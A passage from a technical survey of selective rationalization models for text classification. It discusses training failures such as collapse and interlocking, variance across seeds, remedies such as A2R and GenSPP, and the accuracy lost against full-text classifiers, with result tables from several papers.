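|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one link per premise word | .86 | .85 | .76 | .73 |
| At most one link per word | .86 | .85 | .76 | .73 |
| At most one link per word, with a budget | .85 | .82 | .75 | .68 |
| Sampled alignment | .85 | .85 | .73 | .73 |

ESIM, the full model without these restrictions, scored .86 on SNLI and .74 on MNLI. The faithful versions without a budget score only about one point lower. With a budget, they score four points lower on SNLI and six points lower on MNLI. The budget hardly matters in the standard version, probably because the classifier still has direct access to the premise.

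The label "faithful" is too strong, however, because the linked premise vectors come from a recurrent network that processes the entire premise. Information leaking from unlinked words may partly explain why the loss is small without a budget.

Alignments are also slow to compute because their constraints overlap. A pass over SNLI takes 26 minutes with ESIM and 53 to 56 minutes with SPECTRA. To save time, Guerreiro and Martins stop LP-SparseMAP after 10 rounds in training but allow up to 1,000 in testing.

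Stopping the solver early can change the results. Niculae and Martins tested two mathematically equivalent ways of aligning words on SNLI. Treating the alignment as a single problem gave 84.2% accuracy, while dividing it into rows and columns gave 85.0%. Ordinary softmax attention reached 84.6%, so the choice of solver mattered about as much as whether the attention was structured.

Guerreiro and Martins also examined whether alignments show how a model reasons. They used HANS, a test set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. Their model trained on MNLI got more than 99% of the true entailments right but at most 1.2% of the non-entailments. After they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, it got at least 99.6% right in every category. Yet the two models produced similar alignments.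 The alignments showed which words the models compared, but the difference in accuracy came from how the classifier used them.

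## Why training runs fail or disagree, and what helps

Removing the random draws does not make training reliable. Guerreiro and Martins trained their sparsemax model on hotel reviews five times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random initialization and sampling. The five models classified reviews about equally well, with F1 between 0.87 and 0.92, but they selected different text as evidence, and their token F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.31.

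Noisy gradients, collapse and interlocking can all spoil a training run. The noise comes from sampling masks and grows with text length, as in the 145-word example. On its own, it would mostly slow training. It does more damage in a rationale model because the predictor learns from whatever the generator selects in the early batches, so the words the two networks settle on can depend on chance.

### Collapse to all or nothing

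Collapse is easy to detect because the selection rate goes to 0% or 100%. An untrained predictor has about the same loss whatever words it receives, so at first selecting a word does not lower the loss enough to offset the penalty. If the penalty is strong, the selection probabilities fall before the predictor has learned anything. The predictor then trains on nearly empty texts, so selecting a word still does not help.

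The contiguity penalty makes it harder for the generator to move away from selecting the whole text or selecting nothing. In Lei and colleagues' setting, the penalty for a switch is twice the penalty for a selected word (λ₂ = 2λ₁). If the generator selects the whole text, dropping one word from the middle removes λ₁ but creates two switches, which add 4λ₁. The total penalty falls only if the generator drops at least five neighbouring words together, or three at the start or end of the text. If the generator selects nothing, selecting one word in the middle adds 5λ₁. Changing one word at a time therefore raises the penalty at first from either extreme, and a larger λ₂ makes this increase larger.

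Brinner and Zarrieß report in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* that when they strengthened the contiguity penalty to get longer spans from several joint models, the models quickly began selecting every word or none.

### How interlocking works

In interlocking, the predictor adapts to a poor selection and then has a high loss on any better one, so the generator keeps the poor one. The selection rate does not show whether this has happened.

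Suppose a model may select only one word to predict whether a beer's smell rating is good or bad. Word A describes the smell, and word B describes the look, which predicts the label less well. The table gives the average loss for each combination of the word selected and the word the predictor has learned to use. A predictor that receives the word it has not learned to use can only guess, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

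| | Predictor has learned A | Predictor has learned B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects A | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Generator selects B | 0.69 | 0.30 |

When the generator and predictor have both settled on B, the loss is 0.30. If either switches to A alone, the loss rises to 0.69. It falls to 0.10 only if both switch together. Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, describe such a situation as a game with two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes that neither player can improve by changing strategy alone.

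Moving gradually from B to A does not help here. If the generator selects A in a fraction q of the texts, the average loss is 0.30 + 0.39q with the predictor that has learned B and 0.69 − 0.59q with the one that has learned A. Both losses are 0.46 at q = 0.40. Starting from B, the loss would therefore have to rise from 0.30 to 0.46 before the predictor that has learned A gave the lower loss, but gradient descent moves towards lower losses.

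Yu and colleagues prove that the loss in the general problem is also concave, like the roof-shaped curve in the example. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a linear function of the selection probabilities. With the best predictor for each set of probabilities, the loss is the minimum of many such functions, and a minimum of linear functions is always concave. The loss is lowest at corners, where the generator always makes the same choice, and a corner with the wrong choice can be a local minimum.

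Concavity alone does not trap the pair, however. A predictor with enough capacity to learn both words would have a loss of 0.30 − 0.20q, which falls steadily as the generator shifts from B to A. But the predictor can learn A only from texts in which the generator selects A. If q is 0.01, a batch of 256 reviews contains about three such texts, and they push the generator further from A until the predictor has learned from them. Whether the pair escapes then depends on whether the predictor learns A faster than the generator moves away from it.

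The example also suggests checking a joint model by training a new predictor from scratch on another set of rationales of the same length, for instance from FRESH. If the new predictor reaches a lower loss than the joint model, the joint model has settled on a poor selection.

### A second predictor that sees soft input

A2R, the remedy that Yu and colleagues propose, adds a predictor that never loses sight of the unselected text. The generator gives the sentences or words attention weights that sum to 1. The extra predictor combines the vectors for the whole text using these weights, while the ordinary predictor receives only the part with the highest weights. The networks minimize different losses:

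ordinary predictor: its own prediction loss + λ · D

generator and extra predictor: the extra predictor's prediction loss + λ · D

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two predicted label distributions differ. The generator receives no gradient from the ordinary predictor's own loss.

In the two-word example, a generator with a weight of 0.9 on B and 0.1 on A passes both words to the extra predictor in every review. That predictor can learn to use A, and its gradient then pushes the generator to put more weight on A. Sparsemax lacks this advantage because, as Yu and colleagues point out, its predictor never receives the parts with zero weight, so training does not push the generator to bring them back.

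Soft attention usually reaches its lowest loss by spreading weight over several sentences, so the sentence with the highest weight may not be the best one to show alone. The divergence term counteracts this by penalizing attention weights that make the two predictors disagree. Yu and colleagues prove that the soft objective is convex, and therefore has no poor local minima, but only under conditions that are hard to verify for a neural network. After training, they discard the extra predictor, so the final prediction depends only on the selected text.

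To test A2R, they deliberately biased the predictor by training it for 10, 15 or 20 passes on only the first sentence of each beer review, then started joint training with a new generator. The first sentence is usually about appearance and contains the annotated evidence for aroma or palate in at most 0.5% of test reviews. The table compares Lei and colleagues' design with A2R when each selects one sentence. Scores are in percent.

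| Aspect and passes on the first sentence | Accuracy, Lei and colleagues | Token F1, Lei and colleagues | Accuracy, A2R | Token F1, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 84.5 | 69.2 |
| Aroma, 15 | 80.4 | 49.3 | 81.8 | 51.7 |
| Aroma, 20 | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.0 | 46.3 |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3 | 5.5 | 82.8 | 45.5 |
| Palate, 15 | 77.1 | 1.3 | 80.9 | 27.7 |
| Palate, 20 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 |

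A2R escapes in most cases where the original design stays trapped, but it also fails on palate after 20 passes. Yu and colleagues repeated that run with λ set to zero, which leaves the generator with only the soft objective. In theory that objective should have no traps, but the generator still selected the first sentence in 97.3% of reviews. They suspect that the overtrained predictor's gradients had become too small to learn from.

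A second test began each review with a comma or full stop that usually matched the label, as Zhang and colleagues later did. When the share of matching marks for aroma rose from 70% to 80%, the original design's token F1 fell from 63.4 to 3.4, but its accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 83.3%, so someone watching accuracy alone would hardly notice the failure. A2R kept a token F1 of 53.2.

The evidence for interlocking on unaltered reviews is weaker. On aroma and palate, the original design selected remarks about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven passes. Yu and colleagues interpret this as interlocking, but a generator still exploring would also make poor selections early on. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R cannot guarantee escape from interlocking and adds a parameter to tune. That parameter, λ,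 does not need very precise tuning, since A2R worked reasonably well with values anywhere between 0.1 and 2.

### How much seeds matter

Guerreiro and Martins ran the broadest of these comparisons between sampled and deterministic selectors. They trained each method with five seeds on five datasets, using the same type of recurrent network and frozen word embeddings. The REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax models tended to collapse, so they cut these models' rationales to a fixed length at test time. The table gives the mean of the five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets. For the REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax models, it gives the results with rationales cut to a contiguous span.

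| Method | Hotels, F1 | Hotels, token F1 | Beer, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.62 (0.34–0.72) | 0.14 (0.12–0.15) | 0.35 (0.18–0.42) |
| REINFORCE with moving average | 0.55 (0.34–0.69) | 0.15 (0.14–0.15) | 0.41 (0.37–0.42) |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | 0.36 (0.29–0.48) | 0.42 (0.41–0.42) |
| HardKuma | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
| Sparsemax | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) |
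| Fusedmax | 0.85 (0.77–0.90) | 0.25 (0.09–0.31) | 0.39 (0.29–0.53) |
| SPECTRA | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

The worst of the five REINFORCE runs scored an F1 of 0.34 on hotels, which is about what a classifier scores by giving every review the same label, if the two labels are equally common. That run had therefore learned almost nothing, while the other four averaged 0.69. If only one run is reported, it could be a failed run like this one or one of the better ones.

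HardKuma's five runs on beer averaged 0.37 but ranged from zero to 0.90, and Guerreiro and Martins report that some seeds produced empty rationales. These failures could not be detected from the prediction error, because all five runs had a mean squared error between 0.016 and 0.020, close to the full-text baseline's average of 0.019. Presumably a model that selects no text can do about as well as the baseline by predicting the average rating, which would also mean that the baseline is weak. Lei and colleagues' best full-text network had less than half that error.

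Deterministic selectors predict more consistently, as Guerreiro and Martins conclude, but their rationales still vary. Sparsemax has no sampling noise, so the spread in its token F1 must come from the initial weights, the order of the training texts and other random parts of training. Fusedmax's rationales vary more, because the amount of text it selects also varies widely between seeds. SPECTRA's budget prevents that, and its token F1 has a fairly narrow range on both datasets.

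The comparison does not isolate the effect of the selector, because Guerreiro and Martins tuned HardKuma with particular care and let its rationale length vary. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of how often training fails. If a method fails in one run out of five on average, five runs will include no failures about a third of the time.

### The reruns with BERT

Jain and colleagues replaced the recurrent encoders of two earlier models with pretrained transformers, then trained both models and FRESH. The table gives F1 for the label when the predictor receives the highest-scoring words, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. It omits two HardKuma results because they did not report one, and the range they printed for the other does not match its mean.

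| Dataset | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.59 (0.58–0.61) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| AgNews | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | – | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Evidence Inference | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) |
| Movies | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | – | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| MultiRC | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |

On SST, Lei and colleagues' joint model occasionally failed to train well. One run scored 0.47, while the other four averaged about 0.81, the same as FRESH. On Evidence Inference, even its best run scored far below FRESH, so repeating the training would not have closed the gap.

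FRESH is also unstable in some settings. With contiguous rationales on Evidence Inference, its scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, a wider spread than the joint model's 0.45 to 0.56. Separating the two training stages removes interlocking, but the predictor still has to learn a hard task from about 6,000 examples.

Every HardKuma run on SST was poor, so the narrow range of scores there doesn't show that training succeeded. Guerreiro and Martins got 0.80 from HardKuma on the same dataset, with scores from 0.80 to 0.81. They tuned the model and the Lagrange multiplier, used recurrent encoders and kept the method's own rule for setting the gates at test time. Jain and colleagues used the original settings without tuning them and cut the rationales to a fixed length. The choice of set-up changed the score by about 20 points, compared with at most three for the seed.

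It is unclear from these results whether pretrained encoders themselves make joint training harder. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned only the top two transformer layers, and they suspect that replacing embeddings with zeros harms a transformer when its lower layers cannot adapt. Guerreiro and Martins found their recurrent models competitive with these BERT versions. On film reviews, by contrast, Yu and colleagues list a token F1 of 32.2 for a BERT version of Lei and colleagues' design and 24.1 for their own recurrent version. In both comparisons, the models differ in more than the encoder. Fine-tuning all the layers is still prudent when moving from a recurrent model to a transformer.

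### Less noise, more tuning and better checkpoints

Reducing the variance of noisy gradients has an inconsistent effect on the spread between seeds. In Guerreiro and Martins' tests, the moving-average baseline raised the worst beer run's token F1 from 0.18 to 0.37 when rationales were contiguous. On hotels, when rationales were made of the highest-scoring words, it lowered the worst run's classification F1 from 0.62 to 0.34. Gumbel-Softmax gradients are usually less noisy than REINFORCE gradients even with the baseline, but on AgNews the Gumbel-Softmax model scored between 0.73 and 0.84, while all five REINFORCE runs scored 0.92.

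Better evidence supports tuning the Lagrange multiplier. Guerreiro and Martins report that carefully tuning HardKuma and its multiplier had a big impact on performance and took much less effort than tuning the REINFORCE models. They attribute this to the multiplier's control over average rationale length and to less noisy gradients. Some seeds still produced empty rationales after tuning, so a builder still has to train the model several times.

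Early stopping can return a poor model even when the settings are well tuned. Most training scripts keep the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, with the best validation score and stop when that score no longer improves. While the multiplier is still rising, the model may select nearly the whole text and predict very well. The validation score can then fall as the selection shrinks towards the target, so early stopping returns a checkpoint that selected almost everything. Guerreiro and Martins saw this happen and trained HardKuma for the full 25 passes instead. Another solution is to choose the most accurate checkpoint among those whose selection rate is close to the target.

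The same filter can use other properties of the rationales. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), most models eventually selected the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other class. The paper therefore keeps a checkpoint only if the selected positions have roughly the same distribution for both classes, with a difference of at most 20% in any part of the text. This detects codes based on position but not on word choice, such as the colour words that *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports as a possible code in one of its tests.

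### Restraining or guiding the predictor

If interlocking depends on how fast the two networks learn relative to each other, changing their learning rates should help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, train the generator and the predictor at different rates to limit how sharply the predictor's output can change with its input. In the earlier experiments on FR, the best predictor rate was about a fifth of the generator's. A slow predictor fits poor early fragments less closely, but it also takes longer to learn from a better selection, so its rate cannot be arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues warn that balancing the two rates takes much manual work, which FR's shared encoder largely avoids.

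*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) rates FR as the most effective of the designs that use full-text information to keep the two networks from jointly relying on trivial patterns. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, tested FR on other data. They avoided the beer and hotel reviews because of leakage between the training and test sets, small test sets and annotations by only one person. One dataset consists of random 20-character strings, each containing one of three patterns that determines its class. The other consists of social media posts of up to 30 tokens from HateXplain, with words marked by several annotators.

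They compared FR with MGR, MCD, G-RAT and their own method, GenSPP. MGR trains several generators with one predictor, MCD adds a predictor that reads the full text, and G-RAT adds a soft-attention model as a guide. For the skewed start, they first trained the generator to signal the label through its choice of the first token, as in the earlier test of FR. The table gives token F1 in percent, with the standard deviation over seeds.

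| Method | Strings | Strings, skewed start | HateXplain | HateXplain, skewed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR | 54.1 ± 4.0 | 58.9 ± 3.2 | 31.2 ± 2.6 | 7.2 ± 2.3 |
| MGR | 50.3 ± 11.2 | 37.5 ± 12.3 | 29.4 ± 4.8 | 14.5 ± 4.8 |
| MCD | 65.7 ± 3.8 | 62.9 ± 2.4 | 27.9 ± 1.7 | 13.9 ± 10.1 |
| G-RAT | 50.2 ± 7.8 | 47.5 ± 12.8 | 36.2 ± 1.6 | 34.3 ± 1.2 |
| GenSPP | 76.0 ± 0.6 | 74.3 ± 0.6 | 42.6 ± 0.7 | 42.8 ± 0.7 |

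FR recovers from the skewed start on the strings but not on the posts, so its good result on beer reviews does not carry over to every dataset. G-RAT recovers on the posts, which supports the idea behind A2R that a soft view of the full text can help a generator recover from a poor selection. From a normal start on the strings, every method reaches a classification F1 of at least 99%, but token F1 ranges from 50 to 76.

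GenSPP avoids interlocking by training a new predictor from scratch for each generator in a population, so no predictor carries over what it learned from another generator. Each generator is frozen while its predictor trains. GenSPP then scores each pair on prediction and on the length and contiguity of the rationales, combines the parameters of good generators, adds random changes and repeats the process. In the two-word example, a generator that moves from B to A would get a predictor that learns A, and its loss would be 0.10.

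GenSPP needs much more computing time than the other methods. A run took about 36 minutes on the strings and 78 on the posts, compared with 8 and 4, even though the texts are very short and the networks small. Part of its lead may also have other causes. Only one generator in its initial population had the skewed start. On HateXplain it selected 6.5% of the tokens, while the others selected about 25%, and it learned to select nothing from posts that were not hateful, so an empty rationale is enough to reveal the label. The method demonstrates that fresh predictors help, but it is not yet practical for long reviews.

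A complement predictor guides the generator by trying to predict the label from the unselected words. The generator learns to leave it no useful words. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, adding this predictor raised token F1 on film reviews from 24.1 to 28.0 but lowered it on beer appearance from 72.8 to 68.2, with little change on aroma and palate.

### Self-training in one model

Brinner and Zarrieß keep the classifier from adapting to poorly chosen rationales by training it only on full texts. A single transformer reads the full text and outputs both the label and a mask for each class. To train the mask, they blend the masked-out words into an uninformative background vector and run the result through the same model. The model should be able to predict the correct label from the selected words but not from the rest. These extra passes update only the mask predictions.

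They also replace the contiguity penalty that had made other models collapse. The model gives each word i a weight wᵢ and a spread sᵢ, and the mask value of word j is

mⱼ = σ( Σ wᵢ · exp(−d(i, j)²/sᵢ) ), summed over all words i

where d(i, j) is the distance between the two words. A word with a large weight and a wide spread raises the mask values of its neighbours too, so the mask forms spans by construction. A penalty on small spreads encourages longer ones.

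The table gives token F1 on film reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology, where the model has to recognize which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. Each method selects as many tokens as the annotators marked.

| Method | Film reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 0.508 | 0.270 |
| With complement predictor | 0.465 | 0.286 |
| A2R | 0.486 | 0.264 |
| Self-training | 0.544 | 0.416 |

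Self-training agrees best with the annotators on both datasets, and A2R does slightly worse than the basic design it was meant to fix. But Brinner and Zarrieß don't report how much the results vary across random seeds, and they note that small differences in accuracy between runs are common on the abstracts. Self-training's large lead on the abstracts comes partly from using a separate mask for each class, since an abstract can address several hypotheses at once.

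In exchange for this stability, the classifier reads the whole text, so a word outside the rationale can still affect the prediction directly, and the scores do not measure this effect. Someone who needs to guarantee that the predictor uses only the rationale could train a new predictor on the finished rationales, as FRESH does, but would have to accept whatever accuracy it reaches.

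## What accuracy is lost against a classifier that reads everything

On film reviews, a rationale model can hide 98% of the words and still predict about as well as a classifier that reads them all. On single sentences, scientific abstracts and questions about a passage, the published losses range from about one point to more than twenty. Differences between the texts explain much of this range, but some comparisons also overstate or understate the loss.

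### What a fair comparison needs

The full-text baseline should have the same encoder as the predictor and be trained on the same texts. In Lei and colleagues' 2016 experiments, a linear classifier trained on 260,000 beer reviews had a squared error of 0.0154, while a recurrent network trained on the same number had an error of 0.0087. Even with all 1.58 million reviews, the linear classifier's error was 0.0100. A rationale model with an error of 0.0095 would therefore beat the linear classifier but not the recurrent network.

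A comparison should also report the selection rate at test time and use several seeds for both models. Extra seeds do not remove the sampling error from a small test set, because every seed is tested on the same reviews. At 90% accuracy on 200 reviews, that standard error is about two points, even with five seeds.

The loss in accuracy also depends on how researchers pick the final model. In 2020, Paranjape and colleagues tuned their rationale models for overlap with human rationales rather than for accuracy, which may have widened the gap to their full-text baseline.

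### Where the accuracy goes

A rationale model can lose accuracy because the evidence doesn't fit into the permitted selection, or because the generator picks the wrong text even though the evidence would fit. The predictor may also reduce accuracy, since it learned from selections that kept changing during training and may suit earlier ones better than the final ones.

Two extra training runs help to tell these causes apart. The scores in this example are invented:

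| Predictor | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full-text classifier | whole text | 90 |
| New predictor | human rationales | 89 |
| New predictor | the finished generator's rationales | 86 |
| Jointly trained predictor | the finished generator's rationales | 83 |

The joint model is seven points less accurate than a classifier that reads the full text. Training a new predictor on the finished generator's rationales recovers three of those points, so that part of the loss comes from the original predictor's training. Replacing the generator's rationales with human ones recovers another three, leaving a loss of one point.

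Comparison with human rationales can make the generator look worse than it is. If annotators mark only the passages that support the correct label, they leave out the complaints in a favourable review. This helps the predictor, but the generator has to choose passages without knowing the label. Without annotations, a developer can still measure how much of the loss comes from the predictor. Raising the selection rate will not show whether the rest comes from selecting too little text or from a poor generator, because a larger selection compensates for both.

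### Recurrent models on reviews and news

Guerreiro and Martins (2021) come close to a fair comparison. They used the same type of recurrent network for their rationale models and full-text baselines, and trained each model with five seeds. SPECTRA and the REINFORCE model, whose rationales consist of the highest-scoring words, could select 15% of each hotel review and 20% of the other texts. The sparsemax model's rationales had no preset length. The scores are F1.

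| Dataset | Test texts | Full text | SPECTRA | Sparsemax | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1,821 | .83 | .80 | .82 | .76 |
| AgNews | 7,600 | .93 | .92 | .93 | .92 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | .90 | .90 | .89 | .84 |
| Hotels | 200 | .87 | .91 | .89 | .66 |

SPECTRA scores three points below the full-text classifier on SST and at most one point below it on AgNews and IMDB. On hotels it scores four points higher. Variation between seeds does not explain this lead, since SPECTRA's worst run (.90) is better than the classifier's best (.88), but the test set has only 200 reviews, so four points is about eight reviews. Hiding irrelevant text may have kept the predictor from fitting noise in the 12,000 training reviews, though a larger test set would be needed to establish this.

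The REINFORCE model loses 21 points on hotels with the same encoder, data and budget. SPECTRA's result rules out missing evidence as the main cause, so most of that loss must come from training.

The table omits HardKuma because two of its printed means fall outside the ranges printed with them. On AgNews the mean is .90, but the five runs range from .87 to .88. On IMDB the mean is .87, but the range is .90 to .91. The two means were probably swapped. If so, HardKuma matches the full-text classifier on IMDB and scores six points lower on AgNews.

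A stronger encoder can widen the gap. On SST, the BERT-based full-text classifier of Jain and colleagues (2020) scored .90, while FRESH scored .81 from 20% of the words. SPECTRA scored about the same as FRESH with a recurrent network, so the loss grew from three points to nine mainly because the full-text baseline improved. FRESH is not trained jointly, so interlocking cannot explain its loss.

### Shrinking the budget

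Guerreiro and Martins also trained SPECTRA with five budgets. These results come from a single seed, so differences of a point or two mean little.

| Budget, share of the text | SST | AgNews | IMDB | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | .578 | .870 | .891 | .875 |
| 5% | .726 | .903 | .900 | .867 |
| 10% | .799 | .915 | .891 | .890 |
| 15% | .798 | .916 | .893 | .906 |
| 20% | .803 | .918 | .891 | .895 |

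On IMDB, the budget makes no visible difference to accuracy. On SST, with a budget of 2%, the model is only slightly more accurate than guessing between the two labels.

The main reason is the length of the texts. An SST sentence averages 17 tokens, so 2% is a third of a word and 10% is between one and two words. In a 250-word film review, 2% is five words. Film reviewers also tend to repeat their verdict, so the model can miss most of the evidence and still select a word that conveys it, such as "dreadful".

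The loss depends on the task as well as the length of the text. AgNews items are also short, at 30 tokens, but a budget of 2% still gives an F1 of .870. A single word such as "Nasdaq" usually identifies the topic of a news item, whereas the sentiment of a sentence often depends on a combination such as "not good". Short rationales should therefore work when the text contains repeated evidence or when single words are enough to classify it.

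On SST, doubling the budget from 10% to 20% barely helps, and the model remains about three points below the full-text classifier. Some sentences may need far more than 20% of their words to be classified correctly. Bastings and colleagues' 2019 results fit this explanation, although they used the five-grade version of SST, which also requires distinguishing "good" from "very good". On the validation set, HardKuma matched the full-text baseline once it selected about 40% of the words. On the test set, its accuracy at that rate was 45.8%, compared with 47.4% for the baseline and 42.2% for the Bernoulli model trained with REINFORCE.

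The baseline's score has a reported uncertainty of 0.8 points, so the loss of 1.6 points may be partly chance. The gap between the two rationale models is more than twice that loss, although both selected about the same amount of text. How the generator learned to select words therefore mattered more here than hiding 60% of them.

Bastings and colleagues also counted which words the models dropped. At a selection rate of about 25%, most of the dropped words were ones annotators had rated as neutral, and HardKuma dropped relatively more of these than the Bernoulli model did. On beer reviews, however, the full-text baseline had the lowest error of all their models. Lei and colleagues describe their joint model as performing close to the full-text network on the same task, even when it selects few words.

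### BERT models on longer documents

Paranjape and colleagues found larger losses in their 2020 experiments, which used BERT and selected whole sentences. Their main model, here called the KL model, uses the information bottleneck objective. The scores are F1 in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Dataset | Sentences selected | Full text | Human rationales | KL model | No length penalty | KL model's loss |
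|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 91.8 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 4.8 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 76.6 | 62.1 | 60.1 | 4.7 |
| Movies | 40% | 91.0 | 97.0 | 84.0 | 78.2 | 7.0 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 85.9 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 0.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 71.7 | 46.3 | 43.0 | 5.8 |

The column for human rationales shows the scores of a model trained and tested only on the text that annotators marked. This model beats the full-text classifier on all five tasks, so a small part of the text can be enough for accurate predictions. The KL model's losses must then come largely from poor selection or from the predictor's training. But as in the invented example, the human selections may reveal part of the answer.

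Two of the scores for human rationales are doubtful. On the development set, Paranjape and colleagues report 71.7 for BoolQ and 85.4 for Evidence Inference, nearly the reverse of the test scores, so they probably swapped the two in one of their tables. Either way, human rationales give higher scores than the full text on both tasks.

The small loss on BoolQ is not a success for the KL model, because the full-text classifier itself performs poorly there and leaves little accuracy to lose. On BoolQ and Evidence Inference, the full-text classifier is also given only one passage per document, as the KL model is.

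Accuracy drops most on film reviews, by seven points, even though the model selects 40% of their sentences. The word-level version, which has an extra recurrent network, beat the full-text classifier by 2.5 points, so masking parts of film reviews probably doesn't have to reduce accuracy that much.

### The run without a length penalty

The model trained without a length penalty scores between 3 and 13 points below the full-text classifier, even though nothing discourages its generator from selecting the whole text. Joint training might explain this loss, but the comparison alone is not enough to establish that.

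The fixed budget at test time suggests a different explanation, since it apparently also applies to the model without a penalty. That model's predictor probably learned from nearly complete texts, then had to predict from a fifth of the sentences on FEVER.

A better estimate comes from the runs with a learnable target length, two of which ended up selecting almost everything. These are F1 scores on the development sets, with the share of sentences selected in brackets:

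| Model | Movies | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 88.0 | 90.5 |
| Hinge penalty, learned target | 89.9 (99%) | 89.0 (98%) |
| KL term, nearly everything selected | 91.0 (98%) | 88.5 (96%) |
| KL term, tuned target | 86.5 (40%) | 85.6 (20%) |

When almost all the text is visible, the joint models outperform the full-text classifier on Movies and lose at most two points on FEVER. Combining a generator and a predictor in one model therefore does not in itself reduce accuracy much. But these runs provide little evidence about how much a changing selection harms the predictor, because a mask that selects 98% of the sentences can hardly change.

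### Annotating a quarter of the training data

If the generator selects the wrong sentences, examples of good selections should help. Paranjape and colleagues gave their model human rationales for 25% of the training texts. They replaced the KL term with a supervised loss:

prediction loss − γ · Σ m̂ⱼ · log pⱼ, summed over all sentences j

Here m̂ⱼ is 1 if annotators marked sentence j and 0 otherwise, pⱼ is the generator's selection probability, and γ is a weight. For texts without annotations, only the prediction loss remains.

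As printed, the supervised term rewards the generator for selecting marked sentences but does not penalize it for selecting others. An ordinary cross-entropy would add (1 − m̂ⱼ) · log(1 − pⱼ) inside the sum. Anyone reusing the method should check whether the code includes that term, and what value of γ it uses. The paper states that γ was 1.0 throughout, but its list of settings has values from 0.0001 to 0.5.

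| Dataset | F1 without annotations | F1 with 25% | Full text | Token F1 without annotations | Token F1 with 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 84.7 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 42.7 | 63.9 |
| MultiRC | 62.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Movies | 84.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| BoolQ | 65.2 | 63.4 | 65.6 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 46.3 | 46.7 | 52.1 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Training with annotations recovers 85% of the lost accuracy on FEVER and 91% on MultiRC, but only a fifth on Movies and almost none on Evidence Inference. On BoolQ, the model trained with annotations does worse than the one trained without them, although Paranjape and colleagues count BoolQ among three tasks on which their model matches the full-text classifier.

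Accuracy recovers on the two tasks where the annotations greatly improve the selection. On Movies, token F1 hardly changes, perhaps because the model still has to select 40% of the sentences. On Evidence Inference, about half the passages contain no marked evidence, so the generator often has nothing correct to select. A pipeline that trained its selector on all the annotations scored 70.8 on Evidence Inference, far above the full-text classifier's 52.1, but it used SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers.

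Annotating a quarter of the data can still be a lot of work, since a quarter of MultiRC is several thousand examples. Paranjape and colleagues found diminishing returns from further annotations, so someone building a model could start with a smaller share and add more until accuracy stops rising.

Chen and colleagues (2022) gave the KL model rationales for all the training texts. On SQuAD, where the task is to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, they treated the sentence containing the answer as the rationale, so nobody had to mark rationales by hand. Training with these rationales raised the KL model's F1 from 77.1 to 86.5, compared with 87.2 for the full-text classifier. SPECTRA, trained without them, scored 65.5.

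The sentences each model selected explain these differences well. The F1 score between the selected sentences and the answer sentences was 67.1 for SPECTRA, 86.2 for the KL model and 99.5 for the supervised one. If the generator drops the sentence with the answer, the predictor cannot find it. For tasks like this, supervising the generator is worthwhile when it needs no extra annotation.

### A comparison from 2025

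The more recent *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* compares the label F1 of several joint designs with that of a standard classifier.

| Model | Film reviews | Invasion-biology abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, full text | .965 | .776 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | .930 | .753 |
| With complement predictor | .955 | .703 |
| A2R | .955 | .654 |
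| A2R with added noise | .950 | .618 |

Every joint model does worse than the standard classifier on both datasets. On the abstracts, the simplest design loses two points and A2R loses twelve, even though A2R's second predictor should make training more reliable. The dataset has only 954 abstracts. One abstract can address several hypotheses, so a single rationale may have to include evidence for all of them.

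The paper's self-training model, which classifies from the whole text, scored .975 and .777. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its small lead over the standard classifier to differences between training runs. Such differences could also explain why Lei and colleagues' design lost two points on the abstracts, but a twelve-point loss is harder to explain that way.

Most of the other figures date from 2016 to 2022 and come from recurrent networks or BERT. The gap on SST tripled when the baseline improved, so someone who would otherwise deploy a stronger classifier should measure the accuracy loss against that classifier.

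### Question retrieval: a gain over noisy text

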